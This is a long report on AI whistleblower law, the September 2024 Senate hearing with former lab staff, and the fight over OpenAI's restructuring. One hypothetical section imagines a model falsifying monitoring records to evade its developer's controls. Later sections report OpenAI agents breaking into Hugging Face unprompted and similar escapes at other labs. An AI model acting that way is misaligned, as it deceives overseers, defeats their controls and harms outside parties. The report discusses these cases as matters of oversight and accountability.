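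Lawyers disagree about how much a successful employee could recover. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers to expect claims for damages, injunctions and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for leaving the remedies ambiguous and not providing for compensatory and punitive damages. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. That is a negligible sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. The law also does not mention equity clawbacks, which had been an effective threat at OpenAI.

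### One incident and three witnesses

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is using its newest model for ordinary engineering work. The model falsifies the records the company's monitoring software relies on, so that it can finish a task the software would have stopped. Nobody is hurt, but the company's engineers conclude that the model could evade their control in more serious ways. SB 53 counts this as a critical safety incident because its definition covers deception that subverts a developer's controls outside a test and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company decides the event doesn't qualify and doesn't report it. Three weeks later, a safety evaluator, a contractor and a former employee all know what happened.

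The evaluator works for the company and tests models for dangerous behaviour, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. She may report both the danger and the missed 15-day deadline to the attorney general, to her manager or through the anonymous channel. If she is wrong about the deadline, she is still protected as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. SB 53 does not protect her if she posts the records on X or gives them to a journalist. A colleague who designs the company's website could also report the missed deadline, but probably not the danger itself.

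The contractor found the same records while testing the model for six months through an agency. SB 53 gives him no protection. He may still report the incident, because the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers (California Legislature, 2025), but the company can then end his contract. If he has worked full time for the company for years, he might persuade a court that he is an employee. Federal trade-secrets law would give him immunity for a confidential report to the government, but it would not protect his job. An evaluator at an outside testing firm would be in much the same position, which is odd because labs depend on such firms to find problems.

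The former employee was on the safety team and resigned a few days after the incident. If she reported it before she left, and the company punished her for it, she can still sue. If she reports it now, her position is unclear, because SB 53 protects an "employee" and does not mention former employees. She could argue that an exit agreement forbidding the report is unlawful, since she was still a covered employee when she signed it, but no court has settled this. The safest course is to have a lawyer take the matter confidentially to the attorney general. The law may not protect her shares if the company then leaves her out of a tender offer.

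### New York, Illinois and Congress

All three witnesses would be better protected in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News. It relies on New York's general whistleblower law, which the legislature had already expanded to include former employees and individual contractors. They may report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law has been broken and only one person is threatened. They usually have to try to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent danger. Hochul had proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with language from SB 53, after lobbying by OpenAI and an industry-funded political group. The bill's sponsors resisted, and the final law kept stronger provisions on accountability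 and liability.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Since January 2025, the state's general whistleblower act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they name New York as the only state whose whistleblower law protects more than reports of illegal conduct.

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office justified the bill by citing the "chilling effect" of AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements (*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Schatz, who had led the 2024 letter to Altman, was among the original sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

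The table compares the protection available in California and New York with what the federal bill would add.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, general whistleblower law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All employees for violations of law; safety staff for catastrophic dangers | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
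| What they may report | Violations of law; a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | AI-related violations of federal law; security vulnerabilities; substantial and specific dangers |
| To whom | A government agency for violations; the attorney general or a federal authority for dangers; managers for either | A supervisor or a public body | Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor |
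| Main remedies | Court orders, legal fees and probably damages | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| December 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |

The difference between the federal bill's "substantial and specific" standard and SB 53's "catastrophic" one would matter in practice. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they had reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, which a break-in at one company might not cause. The federal bill would probably have protected the warning.

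The bill also bars companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups support the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center. Yet it remained with a different committee, which handles health, education and labour.

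Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed the bill as pending on November 5. It will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes first, either on its own or as part of the defence bill.

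Its prospects after that are better, though not assured. Democrats won both chambers in November. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that whistleblower protection might get enough votes to override a presidential veto. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including many from Republicans.

New York City has considered paying whistleblowers as well as protecting them. In October 2026, at a hearing where recently departed lab employees testified, its council discussed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, Boston 25 News reported. The SEC already pays whistleblowers in securities cases between 10% and 30% of what it collects. At the top SEC rate, a $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for a violation, would bring the whistleblower $300,000. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity.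 Unless the fines were much larger, a reward would not make up for losing a senior job at a lab, though it might help someone with few shares.

### Whether Anthropic's draft would override the state laws

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The company confirmed this on October 16, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. It would also require developers to maintain whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the text let states keep their own whistleblower laws, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does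 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino's answer is probably right about the clauses themselves. California put its definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "covered employee" in its Labor Code, so a safety evaluator could still report a catastrophic danger even if Congress struck out SB 53's reporting duties. But much of what SB 53 did for other employees depends on those duties. If California could not require companies to report incidents, a website designer could no longer report a company for breaking the state's rule. The designer could still report a violation of the federal rule, which California's general law also covers. These employees would then depend on how strict the federal duties were and how willing the federal government was to enforce them.

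Anthropic has said it will revise the preemption language. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. States could then keep stricter reporting rules. Neither proposal had become law by December.

### What former staff changed

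The clearest result is at OpenAI, which abandoned its lifetime ban on criticism because Kokotajlo refused to sign and other former employees gave documents to Vox. Later pressure from senators made it harder for OpenAI to bring the ban back quietly. Former staff also deserve much of the credit for the federal bill, since Grassley said he introduced it because of the agreements they had exposed. So far the bill has led to hearings and amendments, but it has not become law.

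Their influence on the state laws is much harder to establish. SB 1047 already had a whistleblower section in the spring of 2024, before the "Right to Warn" letter appeared. Kokotajlo and Saunders helped the bill's supporters answer OpenAI, but this did not prevent the veto. New York's broad whistleblower protection dates from a 2021 reform of its general employment law, before ChatGPT was released.

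SB 53 would probably have passed without the letter. Newsom's panel had recommended most of the bill's contents, and Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. The letter may have influenced the panel, which stressed the value of insiders a year after insiders had made the same argument in public. But former staff were probably not a decisive force in Sacramento, since the last round of amendments removed protection from contractors and from most of the people who work at the labs.

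## The US Senate hearing of September 2024

Twelve days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, four insiders argued for AI regulation before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The subcommittee had already held five AI hearings in that Congress, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Sam Altman had testified at one of them in May 2023. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wanted to test the executives' promises at this hearing.

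Two of the four witnesses, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI's board, were already well-known critics. The other two were David Evan Harris, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team and Meta's responsible AI team from 2018 to 2023, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff seven months before the hearing. The chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, put all four under oath (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

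### What Saunders saw at OpenAI

Saunders spent three years on the OpenAI team, later renamed Superalignment, that looked for ways to understand and control AI systems. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), the most serious problem he reported from his own experience was that, for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's monitoring.

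Saunders did not claim that anyone had taken GPT-4, explain how the gaps worked or give dates for them. Confidentiality may account for the missing details, but without them the senators could not check his claim. "Hundreds" would have been a large part of OpenAI, which had about 375 employees in November 2022, according to a New York Times article that Harris (2024) attached to *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*.

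*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reported that someone had broken into a staff discussion forum and taken details about the design of OpenAI's technology, but had not reached the systems that hold the models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the police. A spokesperson said OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem.

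Under questioning, Saunders gave two reasons why OpenAI did not put security and testing first. The company had a goal it called "maintaining research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers down. It also tended to promise customers a release date first and then decide how much safety work to do in the time left, a decision he said was subject to office politics.

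Saunders had less direct knowledge of how the Superalignment team ended. He told the senators that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. He was there for part of that struggle, but left three months before the leaders did in May 2024. Blumenthal read out the public resignation statement of one of them, Jan Leike, who had been Saunders's manager.

### What he inferred and what he forecast

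Saunders concluded that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might therefore miss dangerous capabilities in future models. This is a reasonable inference from what he had seen, since testers with less time try fewer ways of drawing out bad behaviour. However, he did not name a launch at which rushed testing had missed something, and he credited OpenAI with pioneering parts of this kind of testing.

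Saunders also said that OpenAI's newest model, o1, was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced o1 five days before the hearing, long after he left, and had published this finding itself. In its safety report, the company rated the risk as medium because such experts already know a great deal and the model could not give novices the laboratory skills they lack. Saunders did say "experts", but he left out the rest of this reasoning, and a listener could easily have thought he was disclosing a secret.

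He also told the senators that o1 had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest, one he had trained for at school, to winning a gold medal. But by OpenAI's own account, a version of o1 with extra training in programming placed around the middle of the field under contest rules. It passed the gold-medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 attempts per problem instead of 50. An OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score within the usual limits in August 2025, about a year after the hearing.

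Saunders's best-known forecast was that AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", could plausibly arrive "in as little as three years". When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, but said it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. He thought a 10% chance was reason enough to resign from a company that was not preparing for it.

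### What the other witnesses added

Toner (2024) told the senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that many people inside the leading companies expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She said outsiders often took this talk for marketing, but the engineers meant it. Saunders's figure was thus fairly common among his former colleagues, and the two testimonies are not independent evidence that it was right. Toner declined to give a date of her own.

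She also wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Asked for examples, she cited Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without a joint safety board's approval, an incident that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had already raised with Altman. She also mentioned the launch of GPT-4o a day before a Google event. Staff complained after the launch that they had been unable to fully carry out the company's safety commitments.

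Hawley then read Toner a 2023 assurance from Altman that OpenAI tests extensively and brings in outside experts before releasing any system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said one could describe the company's activities that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether a safety team had helped design a product from the start or received it a couple of weeks before launch. A company can keep such a promise and still do too little, which makes these promises hard to enforce.

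Mitchell and Harris described how the same problem affects careers. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, wrote that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". Promotion at Google depended on launching things, so she and her colleagues invented "model cards", which teams could launch. These documents describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided his team at Facebook because its staff could never show in a performance review what they had achieved.

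Mitchell did not accept the idea of AGI that Toner and Saunders used. She said she did not know what it meant for a system to have human-level intelligence, and recommended building models for specific tasks, which people can test more thoroughly. Her worry went back to 2015, when she was at Microsoft and showed her system photographs of a huge explosion at an English oil depot. The system produced a comment about how great it was, because people mostly post cheerful pictures with cheerful captions. She told the senators that developers still had no mature science of how training data affects a model's behaviour.

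Harris focused mainly on how companies avoid rules. He said that neither of his former teams at Meta still existed, and that voluntary restraint fails because less careful competitors benefit from it. He gave the example of Facebook, which cut back viral videos in 2018 and lost ground to TikTok. He had also watched lobbyists in the California legislature arrive at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which makes a legal duty optional.

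Harris also criticised Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, while she sat beside him. He said it was still hosting copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data Stanford researchers had found to contain images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell, who was testifying in a personal capacity, replied that she had not known this and would like to follow up. Former insiders are often free to criticise the company they left, but most now work elsewhere in the industry.

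### What the witnesses asked for

The four witnesses all thought that voluntary commitments had failed and that Congress should pass binding rules. They did not submit a joint list of requests, but their requests overlapped a good deal, as the table shows.

| Request made at the hearing | Saunders | Toner | Mitchell | Harris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties to disclose or document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly to mark AI-generated content |
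| Outside testing or audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clearer liability or redress for harm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licences for AI companies | No | No | No | Yes |
| More public money or expertise for AI oversight | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Saunders wanted whistleblower law to cover risks to society as well as suspected crimes, and the government to name someone worried employees could call. Mitchell had tried to work out for herself when whistleblowing would break her confidentiality agreement. She called existing protections "virtually meaningless", because most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason and deny that it was retaliation.

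Harris, who focused on bias and election deepfakes, noticed that researchers who feared human extinction wanted much the same laws as he did. Agreement was easier because the requests were modest. Toner called hers "light-touch", and nobody proposed a pause. Saunders suggested stricter requirements only for systems that tests had shown to be dangerous. He argued that a disaster would harm innovation more than such rules would, as Chernobyl had harmed nuclear power.

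### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI came closest to replying the day before the hearing, when it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would be able to delay a model's release. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman would leave the committee. OpenAI also promised to limit staff access to information more tightly and add security personnel.

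Saunders had predicted this response, telling the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving" and that he and other former employees doubted the company would be ready in time. An independent committee did address his complaint about release dates, since people who were not selling the product could now delay its release. But part-time directors depend on staff and executives to tell them about problems, and Toner's experience on the board suggested that this was unreliable.

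### Security warnings reported in 2026

In November 2026 Reuters reported on how OpenAI had handled its employees' security concerns. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had warned executives and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some had concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the five said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models.

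Some of OpenAI's directors had also received the warnings in writing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" in 2023 and shared it with them later that year. Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Saunders had also used the word "velocity" for the company's priority when he testified to the senators.

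This supports what Saunders said about OpenAI's priorities more than what he said about GPT-4. The company told Reuters that the shared repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. That statement describes 2026 and does not contradict what Saunders said about the period before February 2024. Nobody has publicly confirmed that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4. The five sources are anonymous, and some may be former employees who had already complained in public, in which case their accounts add less than they seem to.

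OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, answered that the company is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job", but did not address whether managers had ignored the warnings. OpenAI said it now regularly reviews its internal tools under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, who joined in October 2024, the month after the hearing. One of Reuters's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes a post in which OpenAI announced another "security sprint" and more than quadrupled its rewards to outsiders who find critical flaws.

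The same report describes two events that show why the access problem matters. In July, researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and prosecutors do not allege that he stole a model, but Saunders had warned about people who already worked at OpenAI.

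The best evidence for his complaint about release dates is in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report from September 2026. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the emails. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

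### The three-year forecast

Saunders's three-year timeline for AGI runs until September 2027. AI has improved very quickly since he spoke, but no lab has shown that its systems outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI still needed a large group of human engineers to repair its security in August 2026. AGI by September 2027 is not impossible, but a great deal would have to change in the next nine months.

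His forecast of danger has held up better. He named autonomous cyberattacks as one way AGI could cause catastrophic harm. At the same hearing, Toner described AI agents as "pretty basic". Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without instructions to do so, and according to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes. None of these was a catastrophe, and almost any outcome would be consistent with a forecast of "at least 10%". But the attacks came from systems that fall short of AGI as he defined it, so if anything he overestimated the capability they would require.

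### What Congress did afterwards

TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* noted that Congress had passed no AI legislation by the time of the hearing. Some laws on the subjects discussed soon followed, but the hearing did not produce them. On the day Harris testified, Newsom signed two California bills on election deepfakes that Harris had helped write. A federal judge ruled against both in August 2025. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which senators had introduced three months before the hearing, became law in May 2025 and made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

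Blumenthal and Hawley already had an outline for a broader AI law, with licensing and an independent oversight body. Blumenthal told the witnesses that the text would be available "very, very shortly", but the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require companies to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The programme is close to the outside testing that Saunders had requested, though the senators had been working on AI rules since before he left OpenAI.

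His request on whistleblowers has a clearer successor, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, who all took part in the hearing, co-sponsored it. Neither bill had become law by December 2026.

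## The campaign against OpenAI's conversion: the amicus brief and the appeals to attorneys general

William Saunders and other former OpenAI employees also opposed OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control over the company, which they thought existing law already forbade. In April 2025 they asked a federal judge to accept an amicus brief, and she refused. Some of them also wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were already examining the plan and eventually imposed conditions on it.

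OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $130 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary through a management company the nonprofit owned. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors had pressed for a change, and according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised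 in late 2024 would become debt unless it converted to a more conventional company.

### The brief for twelve former employees

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was already suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. On April 11, 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the judge in that case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to accept an amicus brief from twelve former employees. They were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. Four had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name.

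According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the former employees said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance as a selling point in recruiting, particularly with people worried about AI safety, and that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Anthropic also presented itself as a careful lab, so OpenAI's nonprofit governance could well have been decisive for someone choosing between the two.

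The twelve cared about control mainly because of a promise in the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Keeping this promise could cost investors a fortune, and the twelve argued that a company controlled by its shareholders could not credibly make it, because the shareholders would want to race ahead. The nonprofit's control was arguably weak already, since pressure from staff and investors had undone its board's dismissal of Altman. But the board had been free to put the mission first, and the new plan would have left it with little more than a shareholder's vote.

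Markov attached his own three-page declaration, which *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes at length. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Markov concluded that Altman was probably misleading them about the Charter too, and called the Charter "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

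Markov could speak directly about what Altman had told employees, but the rest is inference. Even a proven lie about exit papers would not show that the Charter was a sham from the start. Markov also had conflicting interests. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

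OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation against Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its for-profit arm would have the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. Two days earlier, in its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) had denied that the company was converting, saying that the nonprofit would survive as one of the best-resourced in history. But the twelve had objected that the nonprofit would lose control of the company, not that it would disappear. The comparison with Anthropic was also a poor answer to people who had joined OpenAI because it was different.

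### Why the judge refused it

At the start of May, Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief in a few lines of a longer order. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide. OpenAI had asked her to dismiss parts of the case, and at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. So twelve people's memories of how OpenAI had recruited them could not affect the ruling, even if they were accurate.

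A few months earlier, the judge had accepted an outside brief from Encode, the advocacy group that later co-sponsored SB 53. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have halted the restructuring until the trial. OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent to that brief either. But a judge considering an injunction has to weigh the evidence and the public interest, which gives outsiders more to contribute. She denied the injunction in March 2025, before the former employees applied, so she had already ruled on the question their brief suited best.

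The refusal shows why an amicus brief is an awkward form for former employees. Such a brief works best for explaining the law or the wider consequences of a ruling, which any competent lawyer can do. Former employees can mainly add facts, which courts want to hear from witnesses. The brief still brought the accusations into the news, which may have justified the effort, and former staff testified when the case went to trial in 2026.

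### The letters to the attorneys general

An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can demand documents, hire experts and negotiate with a charity without waiting for a lawsuit. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because it operates and holds its assets there. On April 17, 2025, six days after Lessig's filing, more than 30 people wrote to both attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. They published the 25-page letter the following week on the website Not For Private Gain.

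Ten of the signers had worked at OpenAI. Page Hedley, who was there in 2017 and 2018, headed the list. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry had also joined the amicus brief. The other four were Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Margaret Mitchell also signed, as did law professors and three Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton. An OpenAI spokesperson again pointed out that some former employees now worked at Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported the group's correction that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed this letter worked there.

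The letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), started from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. The signers relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, for the rule that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. They argued that control over a leading AI company served OpenAI's purpose better than any amount of money could, so no sale price would make up for losing it. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

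They also argued that the mission would be harder to enforce after the conversion. The attorneys general could take action if the nonprofit's directors neglected the mission, but they would have no such power over the directors of a public benefit corporation. Only shareholders could sue, and they would mostly want higher returns.

OpenAI argued that its unusual structure made it hard to attract investors and staff when competitors could offer ordinary shares. The signers replied that attracting them helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors do. They said the best reason to believe that was the nonprofit control OpenAI wanted to give up. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't account for the possibility that investors would have walked away and OpenAI would have fallen behind, leaving the nonprofit in full control of a company that mattered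 much less. The signers thought OpenAI had to show that giving up nonprofit control was worthwhile, and it had published no analysis of the question.

They also noticed that investors' public complaints were mostly about the profit cap, and that OpenAI had never explained why lifting the cap required the nonprofit to give up control. This was probably their most useful observation, because the eventual settlement dropped the cap but left the nonprofit with some control.

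The signers asked Bonta and Jennings to ask OpenAI thirteen questions, stop the restructuring in its planned form, and protect six safeguards, including the profit cap and the nonprofit's ownership of any future AGI. They also wanted the attorneys general to give the nonprofit's board the staff and information it needed to resist management, and to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

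### OpenAI's retreat and the terms of October 2025

On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC and would no longer have a profit cap.

Hedley, three advocates and Michael Dorff, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote to the attorneys general again a week later. Their letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), explains why "control" might mean little. A controlling shareholder can usually elect directors but cannot tell them how to run the company, and the directors would still have to balance the mission against profit. In theory, large shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC that neglects its public purpose, but Hedley and the others knew of no reported case in which one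 had. Their requests were now narrower. They wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first. They also wanted either real powers for the nonprofit, including the power to fire directors and executives, or another independent means of enforcement.

Other critics also petitioned against OpenAI, accusing it of breaching a charitable trust and breaking the rules for tax-exempt organisations. In a letter to Bonta on May 15, OpenAI (2025) wrote that their positions had no basis in fact or law and echoed those of competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall".

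Both attorneys general agreed in late October not to oppose a revised plan. Bonta published his terms in a signed memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025), and Jennings published hers in a statement that her office summarised in a press release (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, stays with the nonprofit and can stop a model's release even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

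The table compares the main requests in the two letters with these terms and the company's new certificate of incorporation.

| Request | Outcome | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders put the mission ahead of profit | They must do so on safety and security issues, but not on other matters | Partly |
| The attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce this duty | The attorneys general can act through the nonprofit's board and enforce the terms they negotiated | Partly |
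| The nonprofit can fire the company's directors and executives | It alone appoints directors and can remove them, but shareholders can also remove some with a two-thirds vote; the terms do not mention firing executives | Partly |
| Investors' profits stay capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No cap; the nonprofit gets 26% of the shares, and more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years | No |
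| The promise to stop competing and assist another project survives | The company adopts the Charter as its principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation | Partly |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit has no such right | No |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the for-profit | Most of the company's directors must be independent, as judged by its own board; at least two nonprofit directors must stay off that board within a year | Partly |
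| The nonprofit's board has enough staff, money and information | The company must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | Partly |
| The attorneys general keep watch over the changes | California gets regular meetings, 21 days' notice of major changes and experts at the nonprofit's expense | Yes |
| Directors who undermined the board's decision lose their seats | No such term | No |

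Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. The group regretted that the rule about considering only the mission did not explicitly cover lobbying. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 had shown that this omission matters. Another worry was the nonprofit's right to extra shares. If the nonprofit receives them only when the company grows tenfold within 15 years, the directors who are supposed to slow a dangerous release have an incentive to hurry it.

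The financial terms are hard to judge because OpenAI has not disclosed where the profit caps stood or how many extra shares the nonprofit could receive. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, but it had given up its claim on all profit above the caps. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on the letters, called the outcome "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been" in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. He objected partly to the loss of exclusive control of AGI, which Microsoft can now commercialise until 2032.

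### How much the former staff can claim

OpenAI changed its plan 18 days after the April letter, but the timing doesn't show that the letter was the cause. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, six months before the letter, and her office says that she and Bonta prompted the change. OpenAI may also have had its own reason. Not For Private Gain's November statement cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

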